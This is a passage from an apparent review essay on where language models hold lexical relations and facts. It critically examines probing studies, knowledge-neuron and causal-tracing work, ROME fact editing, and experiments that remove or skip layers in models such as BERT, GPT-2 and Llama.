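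A linear classifier on frozen BERT identified each pair's group with 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. Gawin then tested whether pairs from the same group had more similar vectors than pairs from different groups, and found almost no such tendency (a correlation of 0.04). After fine-tuning on the same task, accuracy rose to 90% and the correlation to 0.77. Gawin concludes that pretraining leaves relational knowledge "latent" and unstructured, and that BERT organises its vectors by relation only when a task requires it.

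The numbers support a narrower conclusion. Similarity depends on all 768 dimensions at once, and the relation may occupy only a few. Suppose every vector has 101 coordinates, each 1 or −1 at random, and one of them gives the relation (1 for part–whole, −1 for functional). A linear classifier can then identify the relation without a single error. Yet two vectors with the same relation have an average cosine similarity of only 1/101, or about 0.01, while the other 100 coordinates push the similarity up or down by about 0.1. The correlation between similarity and relation is

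$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.10$$

so a value near zero is compatible with a relation that has its own clean direction. Gawin's result shows that relation type isn't among the main things that make BERT's vectors similar before fine-tuning.

The 79% is also open to question. The functional group contains many activities, such as "cooking", while the other two groups contain mostly things, so a classifier could score well by recognising the type of word. The functional group was indeed the easiest for frozen BERT, with an F1 of 84 against 77 and 75 for the others. Accuracy fell to chance when Gawin shuffled the labels at random, but this control can't rule out the problem because shuffling also breaks the connection between labels and word types.

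In the fine-tuned model, the match between similarity and relation type starts to climb at layer 5, passes 0.7 by layer 8 and stays above 0.75 from layer 9 onward. This resembles Cui and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning made the largest difference in the upper layers. Gawin gives the layer-by-layer curve only for the fine-tuned model, so we can't use it to locate relations in BERT before fine-tuning. The upper layers are closest to the new classifier, so a model trained to separate three groups will naturally separate them there.

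### Four relations from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, compared three models that predict the next word: Pythia-70M (70 million parameters, 6 layers), GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters, 32 layers). They drew 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, from WordNet and put every pair into three neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". No word appeared in both the training and the test data.

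At each layer they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in the sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among the five labels. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. The table shows accuracy averaged over the layers, with the best layer's in brackets.

| Relation | Pythia-70M (%) | GPT-2 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 46 (49) | 50 (54) | 72 (74) |
| Antonyms | 65 (68) | 68 (73) | 91 (98) |
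| Hypernyms | 50 (54) | 52 (56) | 66 (75) |
| Hyponyms | 55 (58) | 59 (64) | 80 (84) |
| Unrelated | 49 (55) | 62 (68) | 86 (93) |

Accuracy rises with model size for every relation, but the models differ in width, training data and other ways besides depth, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the extra layers. Diera and Scherp rank the relations from easiest to hardest as antonyms, hyponyms, hypernyms and synonyms, and call this order stable across models. In Llama, however, synonyms score higher than hypernyms on the layer average (72% against 66%), and the two are nearly equal at their best layers.

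Antonyms might be easy for a probe to identify partly because many English ones have a visible prefix, as in "happy" and "unhappy". A probe can still learn this cue when the test words are kept out of its training data.

As for location, Diera and Scherp found no layer that specialises in relations. The layer with the highest accuracy varied between relations and models without a consistent order, and its confidence interval was usually wide. They do say that the evidence concentrates in the middle layers, which rests largely on a statistic they call the centre of mass. It resembles the centre of gravity that Tenney and colleagues used, but its weights are the probes' accuracies. With $a_l$ for the accuracy at layer $l$, and layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$,

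$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{a_1 + 2a_2 + \dots + (L-1)\,a_{L-1}}{a_0 + a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_{L-1}}$$

Diera and Scherp divide the result by $L-1$, so that 0 is the bottom layer and 1 the top. If accuracy is the same at every layer, the value is 0.5, just as equal mixing weights put the centre of gravity in the middle of the stack. A value near 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the middle layers are special.

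The statistic changes little even when the curve is sharply uneven. Frozen BERT's accuracy on CommonsenseQA is at chance for three layers and then jumps by 12 points, yet the same formula gives 0.55. The formula weights accuracy from guessing and accuracy from the model equally, which pulls every result towards the middle.

The gap between the average and the best layer is more useful. It is between two and nine points throughout the table, so the probes do nearly as well at a typical layer as at the best one. This supports the broader conclusion that the relations are spread across layers. It doesn't show that many layers help to compute them, because if a relation can be read from the words alone, the residual connections could carry it through to later layers.

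### Redundant hypernyms and compact hyponyms

Diera and Scherp then asked how many internal features a relation depends on. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here, 32,768 features). For each relation, they selected the few hundred features that a probe weighted most heavily. They removed those features from sentences that had the relation, or added them to sentences with unrelated words, and recorded how the probe's output changed.

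In Llama, adding the features raised the share of unrelated pairs that the probe assigned to the chosen relation by 66 to 79 percentage points across all four relations. Random feature sets of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The shift was at most nine points in GPT-2 and was unstable in Pythia.

Diera and Scherp measured the probe's margin, which is its score for the right relation minus its highest score for a wrong one. Removing the selected features lowered the standardised margin by 0.94 for hyponyms but only 0.18 for hypernyms. They infer that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly across many features, so the remaining features can compensate for those removed, while hyponymy depends on a small set.

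The probe's actual answers give weaker support. It stopped giving the right label for 35% of all hypernym examples and 41% of all hyponym examples, but it had fewer hypernyms right to begin with. Dividing by the best-layer accuracies of 75% and 84% gives nearly equal losses of 47% and 49%. This correction is rough because those accuracies come from the probe on the full vectors, not the one on the selected features.

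Diera and Scherp also tested word order by swapping the two words in each pair, so that every hypernym example became a hyponym example and vice versa. Llama's probe fell from 88% to 81% on the former hypernyms and from 89% to 65% on the former hyponyms. They interpret this as hyponymy being fragile and offer it as further evidence of the asymmetry. The result can also be read differently, because the right answer for a former hyponym pair after the swap is "hypernym", and the 65% therefore measures how well the probe recognises hypernyms in unfamiliar pairs.

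All these interventions change the vector given to the probe and measure the probe's answer. Llama never continues the sentence from the altered vector, and Diera and Scherp make no claim about the model's predictions. The selected features are by definition the ones that matter most to the probe, so we would expect changing them to affect its answer. One could test whether Llama uses the features by removing them while the model is running and checking whether it can still complete "A beagle is a kind of ...".

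"Compact" here also refers to the number of features within one layer. A relation could depend on very few features and still be readable in all 32 layers, or on thousands of features in a single layer.

### When the two words never meet

The accuracies for Llama look very different under a stricter test of the same model. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used nouns from a corpus annotated with the sense of each word. They trained probes on pairs of final-layer vectors. The two words in a pair always came from different sentences, and no word appeared in both the training and the test data. From each probe's F1, they subtracted the F1 of a probe trained on random vectors.

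For Llama 3.1 8B, the remaining score was 25 points for hypernyms, 22 for hyponyms, 15 for antonyms and 10 for synonyms. For fastText, which uses fixed vectors and no layers, the scores were 12, 13, 16 and 10 in the same order. The 32-layer Llama model therefore had no advantage on antonyms or synonyms.

The scoring and the data, which contained only 137 pairs of antonymous noun senses, explain some of the contrast with Diera and Scherp's 98% for antonyms. A more important difference is that Diera and Scherp put both words in one sentence, which lets Llama's attention compare them and store the result in its vectors. In the test by Cao and colleagues, each vector comes from a sentence without the other word, so the probe has to make the comparison. Llama may be much better at identifying opposites when both words are in the same sentence than at giving each word a vector that lets a simple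 probe identify them. If so, some lexical relations depend on computation in the layers as well as stored word meanings, much as sentence-level relations do.

Cao and colleagues also measured how much the final vectors depend on the word and how much on its sentence. They hid the word in some runs, and in others they disrupted attention so that the model could not pick out the relevant context. In Llama, hiding the word lowered the hypernym score by 17 points, and disrupting the context lowered it by 6. In ModernBERT, a recent 28-layer relative of BERT, hiding the word lowered the score by 11 points and disrupting the context by 15. In ModernBERT, then, even a relation that holds in every sentence is easier to read from the vectors after the layers have processed the sentence around the word.

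## Where facts are held: layers, neurons and edits

Stored facts have to come from a model's weights, so they are the best candidates for knowledge with a definite location. Researchers have looked for them in individual layers and neurons, and have edited weights to change one fact at a time.

### Facts that the last layer misses

BERT's own word predictor uses only the top layer's vectors. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) kept BERT frozen and trained a separate predictor for each of BERT-base's 12 layers. They tested each predictor on about 52,000 sentences with one word missing, such as "The capital of Germany is ...", and counted how often its top prediction was correct.

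| Source of the facts | Last layer (%) | Any layer (%) | Gap as share of "any layer" | Gap as share of last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (41 types of relation) | 29 | 34 | 15% | 17% |
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 10 | 15 | 33% | 50% |
| ConceptNet (everyday knowledge) | 15 | 21 | 29% | 40% |
| SQuAD (reworded quiz questions) | 13 | 20 | 35% | 54% |

The "any layer" score counts a fact if at least one layer gets it right. For example, layer 10 completes "Rocky Balboa was born in ..." with "Philadelphia", but by layer 12 that word has dropped to 26th place.

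Wallat and colleagues summarise the result by saying that intermediate layers contribute 17–60% of the knowledge found. With $A_{\text{any}}$ and $A_{12}$ for the two scores, the natural way to compute such a share is

$$\frac{A_{\text{any}} - A_{12}}{A_{\text{any}}}$$

For BERT without fine-tuning, this gives only 15% to 35%. Dividing the gap by $A_{12}$ instead gives 17% to 54%, and rounding in the published scores could explain the remaining difference. The headline range therefore probably describes how much the other layers add to the last layer's score.

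Even 15% to 35% may be too high, because a fact counts if the predictor for any of the 12 layers gets it right. Suppose one layer completes every "was born in" sentence with "London" and another with "Paris". Together they are right about everyone born in either city, without storing anything about those people. Training 12 predictors on the last layer alone, and counting in the same way, would show how much the extra chances raise the figure.

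Average accuracy rises from layer to layer, fastest after layer 8, and only 7% of the relation types in T-REx do best below the last layer. Wallat and colleagues infer that BERT stores relational knowledge mainly in its last few layers. But the scores show where the answer becomes readable, and a lower layer may have supplied the information that the upper layers turn into a word. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that the last layers specialise in predicting missing words, which is the task used in the test.

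### What fine-tuning erases

*BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021), an extended version of the study, compared the facts in BERT before and after fine-tuning. It counted a fact as forgotten if at least one layer of the original BERT predicted it correctly but no layer of the fine-tuned model did, and as learned in the opposite case. The percentages below are relative to the number of facts found in the original BERT and are averaged over the four sources.

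| Fine-tuning task | Data | Forgotten (%) | Learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a passage | SQuAD 1.1 | 55 | 16 |
| The same, with some unanswerable questions | SQuAD 2 | 53 | 19 |
| Ranking passages for a search query | MS MARCO | 35 | 17 |
| Predicting masked words | MS MARCO | 42 | 31 |
| Predicting masked words | SQuAD 1.1 | 24 | 22 |

The study compares some of the fine-tuned models with BERT layer by layer. They score about the same as BERT up to layer 6, so most of the loss occurs in the layers above that. The two models fine-tuned to pick answers out of a passage lost the most, perhaps because that task makes little use of stored facts.

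A general decline in predicting masked words could explain some of the loss but not all of it, because the two models fine-tuned on masked words became better at predicting words in Wikipedia text and still lost 24% and 42% of their facts. Lucky guesses probably inflate both columns, though, since a fact that BERT got right by chance at one layer can easily disappear after any retraining.

### Knowledge neurons

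BERT-base has 12 layers, each with a feed-forward network of 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864. Each neuron produces one number, its activation. The network's narrowing step multiplies each activation by that neuron's learned vector and adds up the results. A neuron can therefore work like an entry in a lookup table: a pattern in the text activates it, and its vector makes the model more likely to predict certain words.

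Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT-base for the neurons behind individual facts. For a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ...", they raised one neuron's activation from 0 to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on $P$, the probability of the right answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

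They approximated the integral in 20 steps. If only one neuron changes, as in the formula, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching that neuron off.

A neuron with a high score might respond to the wording instead of the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used an average of about nine phrasings of each fact. For each phrasing, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron, then kept only those selected for most of the phrasings.

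This left 4.13 neurons per fact. That number is weak evidence of how localised facts are, because the researchers adjusted the filter until each relation averaged between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Most of the neurons were in the topmost layers.

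Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing equally small groups of neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect. The 29% drop is relative, so an answer with a probability of 50% would fall to about 36% and might well remain BERT's top prediction. Setting the neurons to zero is also a weak independent check, because the score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability, so doubling their activations is a better one.

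Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by changing the output vectors of about four neurons. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. In another test, they erased the 20 neurons most often linked to facts about birthplaces. This raised BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the right words, by 107% on those facts but by only 1% on other relations.

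These neurons clearly affect BERT's recall of particular facts. But the correct answer keeps most of its probability without them, so other parts of BERT must also supply it. The search covered only neurons at the position of the missing word, so it would miss any information about Ireland that BERT retrieves while processing the word "Ireland".

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every position in the sentence. They used the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ...":

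1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenters save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one word and one layer. The model computes everything after that as usual.

If the answer returns, the restored vector carried information about the subject that was enough to produce it. With $P$ for the probability of the right answer, the effect of the vector at word $i$ and layer $\ell$ is

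$$\mathrm{IE}(i, \ell) = P_{\text{restored}(i,\ell)} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last word piece of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring vectors in the top layers just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, but the effect at the earlier site was a new discovery.

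Restoring only the feed-forward networks' output at the subject's last word piece recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues then restored whole vectors again while holding the feed-forward networks there in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before. The answer evidently depends on what the feed-forward networks in between do with the subject.

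Meng and colleagues propose that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject and add them up, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. In this proposal, retrieval is spread over a range of layers, although it is often cited as evidence that facts have a precise location. Tests of the feed-forward networks usually restore several neighbouring layers together, which limits how precisely the tests can locate a fact.

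The two studies seem to disagree, since one places facts in the top layers and the other in the middle. But they used different models and looked at different words. Dai and colleagues measured neurons at the position where the answer has to appear, while the middle-layer site is at the subject, several words earlier. A model could retrieve a fact at the subject and express it where the answer appears.

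### Rewriting one fact

Causal tracing locates vectors rather than weights, so Meng and colleagues tested whether the weights at the traced site store the fact by changing them with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the matrix $W$ in a feed-forward network's narrowing step as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. An edit might aim, for example, to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

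The key $k_*$ represents the subject. The experimenters run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the neuron activations at its last word piece. For the value $v_*$, they search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the feed-forward network outputs it at that point. A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a ...", so that it remains a landmark. Finally, they update the matrix:

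$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, and it keeps changes to other memories small. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

On GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of test cases and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last word piece and around layer 18, close to the site found by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation that the middle layers store the fact.

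### Edits succeed at layers that tracing rules out

That match was between averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked it for 652 individual facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, recalls correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect for that fact.

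Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was stronger. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, they were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

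These percentages need some care because edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, the conclusion also held for paraphrases, similar subjects and other editing methods. The researchers also designed a task to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

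Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, and summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose five layers each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes a sixth layer add 12 points to "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although the other five layers still add a total of 10 points to "Seattle".

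ROME makes such overriding likely, because it searches for whatever value vector produces the new answer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether edits can also succeed at randomly chosen locations, though for truthfulness in general rather than single facts. A probe identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model as the location of truthfulness. A simple editing method worked far better on these heads than on random ones. But when the researchers optimised the edit for each location, editing 16 random heads worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning for truthfulness without restricting it to chosen heads. Editing a single head was enough for five of the 24 heads they drew at random.

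A successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location unless equally well-optimised edits fail elsewhere. By that standard, ROME's success at layer 6 of GPT-J is little evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

### Do these neurons hold knowledge?

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar, such as the rule that English requires "those horses" and not "that horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Both were as localised as the neurons for facts and lay in the same upper layers.

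Switching off such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and the wrong word. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward networks store associations between words, which they call "token expression patterns", rather than knowledge.

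They also think the shared layers refute the view that syntax sits lower than semantics. I don't think this follows. The search covers only the position of the word to be predicted and scores neurons by their effect on that word, so it would tend to favour layers near the output for any kind of information. Probing shows where a label becomes readable, which can happen in a much earlier layer.

Their tests of ROME reveal more about location. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. ROME made the requested change almost every time on these datasets, but scored much lower on reversed and synonymous wordings.

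Whether a one-way association counts as knowledge is partly a matter of definition, and Meng and colleagues had already noted that the two directions of a fact need separate edits. The old answer survived in the reversed sentence, which matters for the question of location because it means the edit did not reach whatever links Ottawa to Canada there.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the neuron search in the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, taking the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons appeared in the lists for at least 16 of the prompts, which would be strange if each stored a particular fact. Switching off the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. Balogh argues that these neurons regulate the prediction, mostly by pushing it towards common function words, and that the facts reach the last layer through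 attention.

The sample is small, and 20 neurons per prompt is a much looser selection than the four or so that Dai and colleagues kept after comparing phrasings. The result covers only the layer closest to the output, and Balogh leaves open whether it applies to BERT. Still, the result shows that a high-scoring neuron can be one that matters to many predictions rather than one that holds a fact.

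### One neuron for Barack Obama

The best recent evidence that knowledge is concentrated comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for neurons tied to a person or place rather than to a single fact. For each of 200 well-known names, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and chose the neuron that activated most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers.

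To test the neuron for Barack Obama, the researchers multiplied its activation by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

The reverse test used the question "Who is the spouse of X?", with an average of many entities' vectors in place of X. Activating the Obama neuron at X was often enough to bring back the right answer. Activating the correct entity's neuron put the right answer among the model's top five guesses for 63.3% of the 109 questions it could answer when given the name. With the average vector alone, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%.

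The second control makes this stronger evidence than a successful edit alone, because activating the wrong neuron did not work. The same neuron also responded to most misspellings and other variants of Obama's name. However, the researchers tuned the strength of activation for each entity, and multiplying by −3 pushes against the entity instead of only removing the neuron's contribution. They also ran the second test only on neurons that had passed the first, and the effects were weaker in the six other models they studied.

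The neuron appears to supply the person's identity. A single output vector in an early layer probably could not contain Obama's spouse, birthplace and profession in a form ready for the answer. More plausibly, it triggers later layers that hold or assemble those details. Yona and colleagues accordingly describe the neurons as access points, and not necessarily the only ones. Facts could therefore be spread over many layers even if access to them is concentrated.

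*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) provides some evidence of that wider spread. Friedman and Song edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B and compared the model before and after, using a learned dictionary that breaks the feed-forward computation into interpretable features. Across 500 edits, about 14% of the features active in the edited model changed, on average, by more than a threshold based on unrelated facts. Activating or suppressing a single feature rarely affected the answer, while changing a selected group of features affected it considerably.

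The editing method spreads its changes over several layers, which partly explains the wide effect. The dictionary also fitted the edited model less well than the original, which could produce some spurious changes. But when the researchers intervened in the unedited model, they needed groups of features too.

### What an intervention can show

The feature interventions on word relations in Llama measured a probe's answer, but most of these experiments measure the model's own predictions. They can therefore show that a site affects what the model predicts, though showing that the fact is stored only there takes much more evidence.

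Suppression comes closer than editing to showing where a fact is held, because it removes something the model was using instead of adding a competing answer. But it can miss layers that hold the fact and pick out neurons that don't. Suppose an answer needs a score of 5 to be given, and two layers each add 6. Removing either layer leaves the answer unchanged, so neither would appear to hold the fact, although both do. And if removing a neuron destroys the answer, that neuron may only have passed the subject's identity to the layers that hold the fact.

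To show convincingly that a fact is stored at a single site, an experiment would have to show that removing the site makes the fact disappear in every wording and in both directions, while removing comparable sites does not. It would also have to separate the fact from recognition of its subject. None of these experiments does all of this. Suppressing the knowledge neurons leaves most of the answer's probability in place, the ROME edits don't change the reversed fact, and the Obama neuron affects many facts at once.

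## Removing layers and testing harder examples

The mapping between two Qwen models suggested that a deeper model only divides the same work into smaller steps. If so, removing some of its layers should do little harm. Researchers have tested this by removing layers from BERT and skipping layers in newer models. They have also checked whether harder problems use more layers, since a layer that seems unnecessary for easy text might still matter for difficult text.

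### Dropping layers from BERT

Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, removed two, four or six of BERT-base's 12 layers, then fine-tuned the shortened model on seven language tasks. Removing layers from the bottom lowered scores the most, and when they removed four or six layers, scores fell least if those layers came from the top. Without its top six layers, BERT's average score fell from 86.2 to 83.3.

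| Task | 12 layers | 10 layers | 8 layers | 6 layers | Layers removable for a loss of up to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? (SST-2) | 92.4 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 84.0 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 3 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 91.1 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 87.6 | 1 |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 91.1 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 7 |
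| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 88.8 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE, small) | 67.9 | 62.8 | 67.9 | 65.0 | – |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC, small) | 88.0 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 80.2 | – |

All seven tasks depend on meaning, so the table can't show whether semantic tasks lose more than syntactic ones. The same collection includes a grammar task, but Sajjad and colleagues left it out because its scores varied too much between runs.

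Removing layers affects some semantic tasks more than others. BERT recognises duplicate questions almost as well with seven layers removed, but removing just two lowers its score on matching questions with answers by 1.3 points. One plausible reason is that shared words reveal a lot about whether two questions are duplicates, but judging whether a sentence answers a question depends more on how its parts are related.

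The results on RTE and MRPC are harder to interpret. The five-point drop on RTE amounts to 14 answers, and it disappears when two more layers are removed. MRPC is a paraphrase task like QQP but loses almost eight points. It has only 3,668 training examples, compared with 364,000 for QQP, so the shortened model has much less data to relearn what the missing layers supplied. But STS-B has only 5,749 examples and loses almost nothing, so the amount of data can't fully explain the drop on MRPC.

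Because fine-tuning came after the removal, these results show that six layers are enough to learn most of the tasks, not that the top six layers do nothing in the full BERT. The number of expendable layers also varies between models of the same depth. RoBERTa improved on six of the seven tasks without its top two layers.

In 2024, researchers began removing whole layers from much larger models. *Mix-LN* (Li, Yin and Liu, 2024) cites work by Men and colleagues (*ShortGPT*) and by Gromov and colleagues that removed deeper layers with little effect on overall ability. According to Csordás and colleagues, Gromov and colleagues could remove half the layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but doing so harmed performance in mathematics.

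### Skipping one layer at a time in Llama

Csordás and colleagues chose mathematics for their own tests because it is so sensitive to missing layers. They ran the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. To skip a layer, they passed its input straight to the next one. They then measured how much this changed what each later layer $l$ added to the running vector:

$$\frac{\big\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \big\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

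Here $h$ is a vector from the normal run and $\bar h$ is the same vector with the earlier layer skipped. A value of 0 means that skipping the earlier layer doesn't change what layer $l$ adds. They recorded the largest value over all positions and problems, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the lower half changed much of what later layers did, while skipping one in the upper half changed very little. Both affected the prediction of the next word about equally, so the upper layers matter to the output even though they hardly build on one another.

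In a second test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the earlier part of the text and measured the effect on the later part. Skipping a layer in the upper half had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. They conclude that the upper half mainly adjusts the probabilities for the next word instead of computing intermediate results for later use. They call this wasteful because most practical uses depend only on the few most probable words.

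The model's design makes some decline towards the top unavoidable. When layer 61 processes a word, its attention reads the earlier words' vectors as they were after layer 60. What layer 60 adds can therefore reach later words only through the 20 layers above it, and what layer 80, the last layer, adds can't reach them at all. This doesn't explain a sharp drop halfway up, where 40 layers remain.

The location of the drop also varies between models. In Qwen 3 32B, the lower layers work largely independently of one another, and a layer around number 40 gathers much of the information from earlier words at once. The model's late layers still have little effect on later words.

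### Do harder problems use more depth?

A problem with several steps should need several layers, because each layer can only use results from the layers below. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later positions:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

They calculated the score for maths problems at several levels of difficulty, and for factual questions that require different numbers of steps, such as finding the capital of the country where someone was born. They used 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

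A flat score rules out a shift towards the upper layers, but the model could still be using the same layers more heavily. Suppose four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives a depth score of 20/10, or 2. If a harder problem doubled all four effects, the score would still be 2.

Csordás and colleagues also replaced the vector of one word at a time with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers stopped mattering around the middle layers, whatever their step. A model that solved the problem one step at a time would need the numbers for later steps through more layers than those for earlier steps. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear.

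Training seems to affect how many layers a model uses for harder steps. In small models that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic, the later steps of a calculation did use more layers. The effect was stronger when the models had to predict only the answers, not the questions. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on arithmetic changed much less. The researchers judged these results by inspecting a handful of examples, so the evidence is weak.

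Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar tests to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. They measured effective depth, the number of layers that measurably contribute, in three ways. The first is the layer where additions to the running vector stop cancelling parts of it and start reinforcing it. The other two use the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the vector at each layer to get a prediction. The second measure is the layer where this prediction's distance from the final one has fallen to half its maximum. The third is the first layer where the prediction's five most probable tokens overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

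The table gives the results for base models on school maths problems, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model size | Layers in the model | Reinforcement begins | Half the distance closed | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 | 22 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 57 | 59 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth grows with model size but stays a roughly constant share of the model's layers. That share depends heavily on how effective depth is defined, and for the largest model it is 73%, 91% or 94%. The last two values are hard to reconcile with the idea that half the layers are wasted, since the prediction is still far from final until the last tenth of the layers.

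The measures are also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second measure puts effective depth at layer 20 for commonsense questions, layer 1 for school maths and layer 24 for contest maths.

The study found no consistent increase in the depth used for harder tasks. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, reinforcement begins at layer 43 for commonsense questions and layer 46 for both kinds of maths. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning didn't use more depth either. Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better results to the longer text they write. Each token a model writes starts another pass through all its layers, so writing out steps lets it perform more of them in sequence than it could in a single pass.

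### Later layers can change the answer

A layer that only refines a prediction can still determine the model's output. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) followed the predictions of four models from layer to layer. They used a tuned lens, which adds a small learned correction at each layer before applying the model's output step.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of the early predictions of common tokens changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". BERT-base's label for "toronto" changed in a similar way, though that label came from a probe.

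The "guess" may come more from the lens than from the model. The lens has to predict the final output from the information in a given layer, and when there is little information, the best prediction is a common word. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens so that it learned from the most common token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated. This makes a simple training bias unlikely. The result shows that the early vectors contain little information about the next word, but it doesn't show that the model has provisionally chosen "the".

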